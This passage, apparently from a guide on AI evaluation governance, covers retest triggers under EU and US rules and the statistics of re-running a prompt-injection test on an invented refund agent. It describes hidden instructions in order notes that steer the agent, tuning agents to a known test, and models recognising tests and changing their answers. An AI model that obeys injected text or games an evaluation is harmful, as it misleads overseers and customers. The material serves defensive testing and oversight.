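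These policies concern catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, so the web shop can't infer from them that its provider will repeat an injection test after an update. They also don't cover everything the law requires. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

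### What laws and standards require

The legal rules differ mainly in whether they cover changes to the whole system in use, including its tools and instructions, or only changes to the model.

| Rule | When new work is due | What must be redone | Does it cover changes to tools or instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | After a "substantial modification" | The conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements | Yes, if the change affects compliance or the system's purpose |
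| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | When the case for accepting the risks no longer holds; for the most capable models, every six months, with exceptions | The model report and the risk assessment behind it | Partly: new tools can be a reason for an update |
| California, SB 53 | On release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model; yearly for the developer's safety framework | The transparency report; a review of the framework | Only if the developer treats them as a modification of the model |
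| New York State, RAISE Act | Yearly | A review of the developer's written safety plan | No specific duty to retest |
| New York City, hiring tools | Yearly | An independent bias audit | No: a change does not end the audit's validity |
| US medical devices with a pre-approved change plan | For each planned change; also after a significant change outside the plan | The tests in the plan; otherwise possibly a new application | Yes, for software that is part of the device |
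| AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Every three months | Tests by an outside party, including tests of tool calls | Yes, but possibly not until the next test |

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This definition depends on a change's effect rather than its technical form, so a new instruction could count once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

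For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidance uses an indicative threshold based on computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it applies mainly to further training and doesn't address many other changes to a deployed system. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training, so it would not trigger the threshold, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is broader. It treats additional tools, more computing power per answer and changes in how people use the model as possible reasons to update a model report. Google DeepMind's test for later versions closely follows the Code's wording. A signatory still has to judge whether a change is material. California's law similarly requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified, but doesn't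 set the standard.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that current obligations apply mainly to the model. This fairly describes the state laws on frontier models but is too broad for the EU's rules on high-risk systems or for medical device rules.

New York City's rule shows the weakness of relying on a date alone, because a bias audit stays valid for the rest of its year even if the provider replaces the model. Facchini argues that regulators should instead require a new audit when the model changes. Because employers often can't see such changes, providers would have to announce them and identify the model version in every API response. The proposal would remove the delay before announced changes are audited but do little about unannounced ones, so regulators would have good reason to keep the yearly audit as a fallback.

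US medical-device law instead lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn.

The web shop could borrow this idea. Its plan might let the team reword the agent's instructions if the agent still passes the injection test, and replace the model if the team repeats all the tests. A new tool that can move money would fall outside the plan and need separate approval from the head of payments. The plan would be voluntary, since probably none of the laws in the table requires the shop to repeat its tests. The shop isn't a frontier developer, and its refund agent is neither a hiring tool nor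 a medical device.

### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty for providers. The proposal refers to provisions of the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice, but the idea does not depend on European law.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on a benchmark suite; a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test; a dangerous ability that was previously absent | A full re-evaluation, and possibly a new decision on who counts as the provider under the Act | An updated model can suddenly write working malware |
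| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | An update to the documentation | The same model name starts returning noticeably different answers |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokeniser | A logged disclosure within a fixed period | The provider replaces its injection filter |

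The main advantage is that small changes don't automatically require a full safety evaluation. A provider that edits its system prompt every week can log each edit and repeat the full evaluation only if there is evidence of a larger effect. The component trigger also covers changes that leave the model untouched, which a compute-based threshold would not catch.

A provider can't know whether a change has set off the capability trigger until it measures the model's capabilities. Suppose a provider replaces its injection filter. The component trigger requires it to disclose the replacement, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the new filter is weaker. Unless the provider also runs a short safety test, it won't record the change in refusals that would require a full re-evaluation. The scheme therefore needs a rule for when to run the short test. Google DeepMind's framework has such a rule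 for training, which is to compare capabilities after each round of post-training. A provider could likewise run the short safety test after every change to a component that affects safety.

The drift trigger would help when a component change has unexpected effects, but it requires only a documentation update. As with the monitoring methods described earlier, the web shop would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to run its own injection test.

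Abraham and Bucknall have specified the system but not tested it. They treat any numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should matter and how much drift is too much. They expect providers to resist because formal thresholds raise costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced updates. They respond that companies in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already follow formal rules on disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

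Outsiders would also need to be able to check whether a provider had followed the rules. Many providers' terms could discourage independent testing, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, audits or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

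### Does a fixed threshold invite tuning to the test?

A rule with a known threshold gives a developer a reason to improve the score instead of the system. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal. A provider could keep its model's behaviour stable on the reference prompts while it changes on other prompts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

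Engineers can tune an agent to a test without meaning to cheat. Suppose the web shop's new agent fails the injection test because it obeys hidden text in the order notes. An engineer responds in the normal way, by adding an instruction to ignore requests in order notes, then runs the test again and repeats this for each remaining failure. After a few rounds, the agent passes all 30 scenarios, but it may be no better at resisting the attacks that customers will send.

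Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and expect either measure to reduce the problem without eliminating it. The shop could keep its 30 familiar scenarios and add 30 new ones each time, written by someone who doesn't work on the agent. If the agent obeys hidden text in 1% of attempts in the familiar scenarios and 8% in equally difficult new ones, the team has probably tuned it to the test. The 5% threshold can stay public, since knowing it doesn't help anyone pass an unfamiliar test.

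A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the rule compares every version with the last one that was fully evaluated.

Leaving the decision to experts, with no fixed threshold, avoids tuning because there is no number to optimise for. But a company under pressure to release a model can persuade itself that the model is not "significantly" more capable, and an outsider can show that a score exceeded a published limit much more easily than that a judgement was unreasonable. A fixed threshold therefore works better as a minimum. The developer must act when a model reaches it, but experts can also demand a new evaluation below it.

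A team that knows when the next test is can also tune to the date, by postponing a risky change until the day after. Random dates make this harder. If the shop gave each week a 1 in 13 chance of a test, it would run four a year on average, and nobody could plan around them. But a given half-year would have about a one in eight chance of passing without a test, so the shop would still need a deadline for the next one.

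## Repeating an evaluation so that results can be compared

When a trigger requires the web shop to repeat its injection test, the team wants to know whether the new agent obeys hidden text more often than the March agent did, and whether the rate is low enough to keep the new agent in service. To answer the first question, the team needs two runs that differ only in the agent.

### What has to stay the same

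The team should send the same messages, allow the same time and number of attempts, and apply the same scoring rules. Only the model and the tool list should change, because they are what the team wants to compare.

Each run also has to start from the same state. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe tests of a food-ordering agent where this went wrong. Their test software kept running between passes, so an order from one pass was still stored during the next, and tests that listed orders failed. As a result, every fault they studied seemed to break order listing as well. They found the cause by running the unchanged agent twice and seeing that the results changed. The shop can do the same check before it compares results.

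Sometimes part of the test has to change. What the team can do then depends on which part it is.

| What has changed | What the team can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The messages | Run the March configuration and the new one on the new messages | The provider must still serve the old model |
| The scoring rules or the judging model | Re-score the stored March transcripts | The team must have kept transcripts and outcomes |
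| The test copy of the shop | Run one unchanged agent in both copies | Costs an extra run |
| The messages, after the old model has retired | Compare only the messages that both runs used, and start a new baseline | The new messages have no history |

If a stricter judge finds 9 successes in the March transcripts instead of 6, the team should compare the new result with 9. Re-scoring can't show how the March agent would have reacted to a message it never received.

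Running both configurations in the same week also sends them both through the provider's current filters, so a filter change since March can't explain a difference between them. If the March configuration now gives a very different result from its baseline, something outside the team's records has probably changed.

### From 6 successes to 15

The shop's injection test has 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways, which makes 300 messages. In this invented re-run, 15 of the messages succeed against the new agent. Because the team used the same messages in March, it can match each result with the March result for the same message.

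| | Succeeds against new agent | Fails against new agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in March | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Failed in March | 12 | 282 | 294 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

An unpaired test uses only the totals. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would split 21 successes between two groups of 300 at least as unevenly as 6 and 15. This would happen 7.3% of the time (*p* = 0.073), so at the usual 5% level the team could not conclude that the rate had changed.

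A paired test uses only the 15 messages whose result changed. If the new agent were no more or less vulnerable than the old one, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 15 tosses would come out at least as unevenly as 12 to 3. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives the formula as

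*p* = min(1, 2 · Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) · 2^−(*b* + *c*)), summed over *k* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

For the shop this is 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768, or 0.035, so the paired test does find a change at the 5% level.

The two tests give different results because three messages succeeded both times. These add three to each total, so the unpaired test compares 15 with 6 while the paired test compares 12 with 3. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) attributes the advantage of pairing more generally to controlling for item difficulty. Some messages are better attacks than others, and that variation adds noise to a comparison of totals but cancels out when each message is compared with itself.

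*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a more striking case from research on models that change their answers when users object. Two types of objection changed one model's answers at rates less than a percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one type worked, one succeeded about three times for every ten times the other did.

The team has to choose its test before it sees the data. A common approximate version of the unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.046 for the same totals, so someone who wanted a particular answer could find a test that gave it. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model, set a significance level of 0.01 and a minimum effect of 5 percentage points in advance. By that rule, the shop's rise of 3 points would not count as a change. A 5-point minimum may be sensible for accuracy, but an injection rate could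 rise from 2% to almost 7% without counting as a change.

Both tests also treat the 300 messages as independent, even though ten wordings of the same attack are related. If the 12 new successes came from 12 different scenarios and the 3 new failures from three others, counting by scenario gives the same *p* of 0.035. If the 12 came from two scenarios and the 3 from another, then two scenarios got worse and one got better. That is no evidence of a general change, although the agent would still have two weaknesses that someone should fix.

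### Whether the new rate is acceptable

A rate can rise significantly and still be harmless, or be dangerous without having risen, so the team judges whether the new rate is dangerous by comparing it with the 5% limit it set before the March test.

| Run (invented) | Successes | 95% interval | Upper end within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March agent | 6 of 300 | 0.7% to 4.3% | Yes |
| New agent | 15 of 300 | 2.8% to 8.1% | No |

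(One-sided 95% upper bounds would be 3.9% and 7.6% and would lead to the same conclusions.) The claim that hidden text steers the agent in at most 5% of attempts no longer has support. The run doesn't refute the claim either, because the true rate could be 3%. Under Srivastava's rules, the claim is therefore unresolved.

The team can run 700 more attempts to look for a clearer answer, but it must combine the results with those from the first 300 rather than replace them. The claim would then be supported if at most 36 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, which means at most 21 of the new 700.

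A result of "no significant difference" would not have shown that the rate was unchanged. If the true rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, with a similar overlap between the two runs, the paired test on 300 messages would have detected the change only about 30% of the time.

This problem is worse for the over-limit test, where the new agent again makes no payment in 300 attempts. As in March, this puts the rate below about 1% for attempts like those in the test, but it doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. The paired test can't detect a difference when no result has changed, and if the rate had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 200, the second run would still have had a 22% chance of showing no payments. The two runs can't be combined into 0 of 600, which would lower the bound to 0.5%, because they tested different agents.

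### Why each case needs several runs

An agent given the same message twice may act differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that benchmark scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) traces such variation to ambiguous tasks, tool errors, retry rules, timeouts and the test environment, as well as the model's sampling.

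An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its average across tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The two models' ranking on this task reversed between the first run and the last.

If the shop tests a message that works 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of making it look harmless. Ten runs would have a 65% chance of exposing it. An attacker who tried the same message twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting both the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@*k*) and the chance that all *k* do (pass^*k*). For attacks, pass@*k* is the more important figure.

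When the number of tests is limited, repeating messages leaves room for fewer different ones. To estimate an average rate, 300 different messages are usually more informative than 30 messages sent ten times each. To find out whether a particular message has become dangerous, the team has to repeat that message. It could do both by sending all 300 once, then sending the 15 whose results changed ten more times to each agent. Some of the 12 new successes will probably turn out to be messages that had always worked occasionally.

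### Release gates and the trouble with one score

A release gate is a check that blocks a new version unless its results meet thresholds set in advance. The choice of score matters a lot. In this invented example, the shop's full test set includes 600 ordinary customer requests.

| Failures | March agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Injection (300 attempts) | 6 | 15 |
| Over-limit refund (300 attempts) | 0 | 0 |
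| Ordinary requests (600 attempts) | 60 | 40 |
| Overall pass rate | 94.5% | 95.4% |

The new agent would pass a gate based on the overall pass rate and count as an improvement, even though injections succeed against it two and a half times as often as against the old agent.

Zhang, Wang and Lei measured this masking on their ordering agent in June 2026. They divided the software around the model into layers, such as one that interprets product names and one that checks prices. Each layer has its own group of tests, which they call a slice, and none of the tests calls a language model. The set holds 238 cases in 23 slices. The 225 cases that test single layers run in 2.39 seconds, fast enough to run after every code change. If any slice falls below its stored pass rate, the gate blocks the change.

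The gate was tested by breaking seven layers one at a time. Disabling the filter for off-topic requests made 4 of the 11 cases in its slice fail, which lowered the slice's pass rate by 36 points but the overall rate by only 1.7. Across six of the seven faults, the overall rate fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the rate for the broken layer's slice fell by 25 to 91. The seventh fault, in the layer that resolves product names, affected nine slices because other layers depend on that layer. The broken layer's slice was the worst affected for five of the seven faults and among the worst three for all seven.

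As the researchers acknowledge, a slice is almost certain by design to fail when someone breaks the layer it tests. The overall pass rate also hides less here than the figures suggest. These tests have no random variation and the stored pass rate was 100%, so a gate that blocked any drop in the overall rate would have caught all seven faults too. The slices mainly help locate faults. They matter more for detection when a test involves a model, because the gate then has to tolerate some variation, which can hide a two-point drop.

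The evidence on real faults is less encouraging. The researchers restored two old bugs from the agent's history, and neither changed the result of any slice, because no test covered the behaviour. In another case, a series of fixes had made the agent fail to place orders that customers had confirmed, in about half of the conversations in the affected period. The relevant slice had no tests, and people found the fault by reading transcripts. The software does report such a slice as "uncovered" instead of 100%, so the team can see where tests are missing. And since the stored results describe current behaviour, the gate would treat any mistake that was already there when the team stored them as correct.

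Tests that don't run the model can cover the shop's payment check but not its resistance to injection. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes gates for the model's own behaviour. A team sets requirements with thresholds, groups its tests by type of risk, and reviews any update that misses a threshold in any group. The paper's example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations.

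In their small manual trial, they gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, with three to five runs each. Output in fixed formats changed more between models than code for databases or logins did. One model, for instance, wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which the researchers take as a sign of an unannounced update. With so few runs, the failure could equally be ordinary variation, which they observed elsewhere in the trial. They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them and how many runs a decision needs.

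The number of runs matters most for thresholds of zero. Five runs without a security violation show only that the rate is below about 45%, so a requirement of "no violations" is easier to meet the less a team tests. A gate should state the number of runs along with the threshold. A gate also works only if the team decides when an update goes live. If a provider changes the model behind an alias, customers are already using the new version when it fails the test, and the team can only switch to a fallback.

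### How much to run

At the invented price of 10 cents an attempt, the injection test costs 30 euros for one configuration and 60 for two. Time can be the bigger constraint. The median conversation with the ordering agent took 73 seconds, longer than the whole set of model-free tests. At that speed, the 300 attempts for one configuration would take about six hours if run one after another.

| Choice (invented figures) | Attempts | Cost | What it can show |
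|---|---|---|---|
| Injection test on both configurations | 600 | €60 | Whether the rate changed, and whether it is acceptable |
| All three existing tests on the new configuration | 899 | €90 | Whether each known failure stays within its limit |
| Sentinel set of 30 messages | 30 | €3 | Whether something has gone badly wrong |

The team can select tests by working out which results a change affects. The number of attempts each test needs depends on the smallest difference in results worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the shop would need roughly 800 messages per configuration, again assuming a similar overlap.

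A sentinel set made up of attack messages that have succeeded before is good at revealing damage, but its success rate can't be compared with the 5% limit, which applies to the full mix of attacks. The set can also make a repair look more effective than it is, because messages chosen for having succeeded once will tend to succeed less often the next time, even if nobody has changed the agent. The team can avoid this error by running the repaired and unrepaired versions on the same set.

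### Tests that go out of date

The correct answer to a test can change. If the shop raises its refund limit to 150 euros, a test that still treats a refund of 120 euros as a failure will mark correct behaviour as wrong. Stored transcripts help here too, because the team can apply the new rule to old runs and see which results change.

Other test items were faulty from the start. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) describes an audit of 135 questions about Mexican regulations, after which the researchers still counted only 98 as answerable from the evidence. Before the audit, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-4-Maverick differed on 11 questions, 9 to 2 in Qwen's favour. Ten of those were among the 37 questions the audit reclassified, so only one difference remained. The earlier gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065), but a reader might well have taken it for a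 real lead.

Judging models change as well. A team can keep a few dozen transcripts that people have scored by hand and have the judge score them before each evaluation. If the judge's verdicts on these have shifted, the team should re-score the old run before comparing results. Correcting the judge removed an apparent difference between two models in the *Enmo Safety* tests described earlier.

Tests can also become saturated. METR ran into several of these problems at once in 2026.

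### METR's re-measurement

METR estimates the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. In January 2026, with *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and replaced the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it revised or removed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

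METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software around them, or had been far from the best when they came out.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
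| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR measured faster progress on its new tasks than on its old ones, even though it added no new models. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time for time horizons fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Comparing GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new score would have mixed the effect of changing the tasks with real progress. METR could not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines old and new scores, and it labelled that trend a hybrid.

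Because tasks and software changed together, METR also had to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks in both software packages and compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old package. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both packages, and the estimates were nearly the same (for o3, 116 and 119 minutes). METR therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation. Of the published examples discussed here, this is the most thorough comparison of an old test with a new one. It was possible because the old models and the old software still worked.

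In March, METR found that a term in its statistical model had mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures above predate this correction. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains the error and tests how much other modelling choices affect the estimates. METR could do this without new runs because it had kept the result of each attempt. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the two versions of the measurement separately and links to the code and raw data.

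The same analysis shows that a score becomes fragile when a test is nearly too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and extended it toward longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate by 40%. METR described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

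### Maintenance fields in Evaluation Cards

Readers of a published score often can't tell whether anyone still maintains the test behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public reporting system that combines information about tests, runs and models in one record. One of its five categories covers what happens to an evaluation after publication, including access to its data, later use and maintenance. A voluntary field, `lifecycle_status`, records whether a model or benchmark is actively maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version.

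The system can't fill in the status field from existing sources. It displays a status only if a developer supplies one, so a missing status may mean that the test is fine or that everyone has abandoned it. The field also describes the test or the model rather than the individual result, so a well-maintained benchmark can still include a score from a configuration that nobody uses any more.

There is little reason to expect developers to fill it in reliably. When Reuel and colleagues applied their system to over 100,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

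### When the fault comes to light later

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests in environments run by outside evaluators. In OpenAI's case, the environment was supposed to have no internet access but did. The evaluator, Irregular, traced its customers' disclosures to a single problem in one test scenario. In light of these events, a commentary in SC Media suggests that anyone who buys such tests ask whether the evaluator could tell which customers' runs were affected if it discovered three months later that its environment had been misconfigured.

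The commentary proposes a dated record for every run, with:

- the version of the test environment or harness;
- the network access that was actually in force, which may differ from what the contract promised;
- the list of permitted targets;
- the model and safeguards as run;
- whether customers shared the environment;
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

It also suggests two contract terms. The first would require the evaluator to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The second would require the evaluator to check past runs against the faulty configuration on request. These are one commentator's suggestions, and there is no report of a contract that includes them. However, Anthropic's review, which went through more than 141,000 runs and found three cases, shows that such a search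 is feasible where records exist.

The same record would protect the web shop from a false conclusion about its agent. For example, the team might learn in October that the email tool in its test copy had silently failed from 1 February to 20 March. Any hidden instruction to send data by email would then have looked like a failed attack on 12 March, even if the agent had obeyed it. The baseline of 6 successes may therefore be too low, and some of the 12 "new" successes may be attacks that would have worked in March if the email tool had been working. In that case, the rise from 6 to 15 would be partly due to the repair of the test copy.

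If the team recorded which version of the test copy each run used, it can list the affected runs and keep the rest. Without that record, it would have to doubt every result from that environment. The team may also be able to save part of the March run, because the transcripts show every tool call. It can re-score an attempt to send an email as a success whether or not the email was actually sent, but attacks that depended on what happened after the email would need a new run.

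### What a fixed test leaves out

Even a well-kept fixed test covers only the failures somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while trying out a model trained for long tasks, and that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

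OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, find regressions and check whether repairs worked. These tests cover only known risks in selected settings, and models may recognise a test and adjust their answers. In adversarial auditing, AI agents search for violations that neither ordinary use nor fixed tests reveal. What they find depends on their access and resources, so it doesn't indicate how often a failure occurs in real use.

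Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. RBC-Ukraine reports an OpenAI finding that models that did more "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how they are being evaluated, followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A fixed test can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use. If that error differs between two models, the difference in their scores will partly reflect it, even if the messages and scoring rules are identical.

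The shop can check for this by reading a sample of real conversations in which customers' messages contained hidden text and comparing the agent's behavior in them with its test results. The team should add attacks found this way, or by a hired tester, to the next version of the test. It should then report the rate for the original 300 messages separately, or also run the old agent on the new messages. Otherwise the injection rate will probably rise simply because the attacks have improved.

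## Linking results to the policies that rest on them

The web shop's latest injection test, with 15 successes in 300 attempts, no longer supports the claim that hidden text steers the agent in at most 5% of attempts. The team now must find out which of the shop's rules relied on that claim. That is quick only if someone has recorded the links between each rule, the evidence for it and the decision to let the agent run.

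### The chain for the refund agent

The table shows these links for three of the shop's rules. All the entries are invented.

| Link | Refund limit | Refunds without approval | Order details by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clause | Refund policy, clause 4: the agent refunds no more than 100 euros | Refund policy, clause 7: refunds need no approval while hidden text steers the agent in at most 5% of attempts | Data policy, clause 2: order details go only to the customer who placed the order |
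| Failure mode | A larger refund goes through | The agent obeys hidden text | The agent emails the details to someone else |
| Control | Limit check on the payment server | The provider's injection filter | The mail server delivers only to the address on the order |
| Test | 299 over-limit requests sent directly to a test copy of the server | 300 messages with hidden instructions | None |
| Result | 0 payments | 15 successes; the true rate could be as high as 8.1% | None |
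| Authorisation | Refunds up to 100 euros run automatically | The same | The agent sends email without review |

A manager can see what evidence supports a rule by reading down a column. A direct test of the server supports the refund limit, but no evidence supports the data policy, even though the agent already sends email without review.

An engineer who learns that a result has lapsed can read up the column to find the rule and down to find the authorisation. The lapsed injection result undermines clause 7 and the permission to make refunds automatically. Clause 4 is still supported, because the server rejects large refunds no matter how often hidden text steers the agent.

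Some results support more than one rule. Suppose that in April the author of the data policy let the agent send email without review because only 6 of 300 injections had succeeded in March. The payments team may not know this. If each result lists the rules that cite it, the team can find both rules at once, without having to search every policy document for references to the test. Srivastava's evidence records list the claim and the authorisation that depend on a result but have no field for the policy clause, so the shop would have to add one.

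### When the policy changes and the agent doesn't

A policy change can make a result stale even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the shop requires a photo before any refund for damaged goods. In a test of 200 requests without a photo, the agent paid 12 refunds, a failure rate of 6%. The shop then drops the requirement for goods under 30 euros, which covers 120 of the requests and 9 of the refunds. Under the new policy, the agent failed in 3 of the remaining 80 cases, or 3.8%.

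The team can work this out from stored transcripts. But the transcripts don't show how the agent handles the new boundary, for example when a customer claims that a 45-euro lamp cost 29 euros, because nobody had a reason to test that before.

A stricter policy can make old transcripts harder to re-score. If the shop forbids refunds to bank accounts that customers changed within the past week, the team can't re-score old transcripts unless they show when each account was changed. Lowering a threshold can also mean that an existing result no longer supports the policy, even without a new test. For example, the March injection result would not have supported a limit of 1%.

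The refund rules also appear in the agent's instructions, and someone may update the policy but forget to update the instructions. The policy therefore needs version numbers. The configuration record should include the version the instructions are based on, and the test result should include the version the scorer applied. If version 5 of the policy is in force and differs from version 4 on the point tested, the instructions and the scorer could each use either version, giving four possible combinations.

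| Version in the instructions | Version used for scoring | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | A result that applies to the current policy |
| 4 | 5 | Failures, because the agent follows old rules |
| 5 | 4 | Failures, although the agent behaves correctly |
| 4 | 4 | A pass, although the agent breaks the current policy |

The last combination is the most dangerous because nothing looks wrong. R-BED would not catch it by default, because the possible dependencies Srivastava lists range from the model to the monitoring settings but don't include policies. The team would have to add the policy version as a dependency. Outsiders can't check this for a provider's published results, since no provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined ties its content policy to a model version.

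### How far a team may rely on a control

Two of the shop's rules depend heavily on controls, and the chain should show how much is known about each control. Srivastava's four levels of control assurance are cumulative, so a control at one level must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

| Level | Requirement | Limit check (invented) | Mail server's address rule (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
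| Present | The control exists and the team has recorded it | Yes | Yes |
| Designed | A review finds that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way round it, and that it fails safe | Yes | No review yet |
| Observed | Its measured effectiveness meets thresholds set in advance | Yes: fewer than about 1% of over-limit requests get through | No test yet |
| Verified | An independent party has checked the evidence of effectiveness | No: only the shop's own team has tested it | No |

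A control fails safe if a fault in it leads to the safer outcome. If a payment limit check crashes, for example, payments should stop rather than go through unchecked. A control that misses its threshold in a test keeps the status "designed", however much testing the team has done.

For severe or irreversible harms, "observed" is only the minimum, and Srivastava expects controls to reach "verified". He rates severity by what could happen without the control. Otherwise a team could call a data leak a minor risk because the mail server prevents it, then decide not to test the mail server because the risk is minor.

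Human approval needs a different test. Srivastava wants testers to plant known errors among real cases, at a realistic workload, and measure how many the reviewers catch. They should also measure how many correct requests the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything is not an effective control. A perfect score in a few trials is weak evidence. In his invented example, all ten drills led to a timely intervention, but the lower end of the 95% interval for the intervention rate is only 69%.

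Adding a second control helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a server check misses 10% of bad refunds and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% get past both. But if both rely on the same faulty order record, the reviewer may miss every bad refund the server misses, and 10% get through. Srivastava therefore uses the whole range from 0 to 10% unless a team has evidence of independence.

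### What happens when evidence lapses

R-BED has five possible decisions about a system.

| Decision | Meaning | In the web shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Operate within stated limits on current evidence | The agent looks up orders |
| Restrict | Operate only under explicit limits while evidence is incomplete | Staff approve every refund until the injection claim regains support |
| Escalate | Pass the decision to a higher authority, and allow nothing new meanwhile | The head of payments refers a possible data leak to the managing director |
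| Remediate | Don't extend operation; fix the fault and have someone independent retest it | The team adds a filter for hidden text |
| Stop | Suspend or retire the system, or one of its capabilities | The team disconnects the bank-details tool |

The decision depends on how the evidence lapsed. A result that has only passed its review date has the same effect as one marked "retest", while an expired or invalid result leaves its claim unresolved. When a control on a severe harm fails its retest, Srivastava's default is to escalate, and to stop if there is no other barrier. If such a harm has occurred, the default is to stop until someone has reviewed the case.

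Srivastava limits when a team can restrict a system as a compromise. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, the team must name a tested control outside the model that prevents that harm. Reducing the number of customers isn't enough, because an agent that handles 5% of the shop's messages can still send a customer's address to a stranger, and nobody can take it back. The shop would first have to test the mail server, and until then the agent should not send order details by email.

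Srivastava's worked example suggests that the rules are stricter than he intends. Tests refuted its claim that a planted note can't override the refund policy, and planted notes still led to over-limit requests after a new control had stopped the payments. The rules forbid full deployment while any material claim is refuted, yet Srivastava writes as if the agent needed only evidence on another claim and a sign-off. Read literally, the rules would permanently bar any agent whose team had claimed complete resistance to injection. A team would do better to make a claim it can meet, for example that no injected request leads to a payment.

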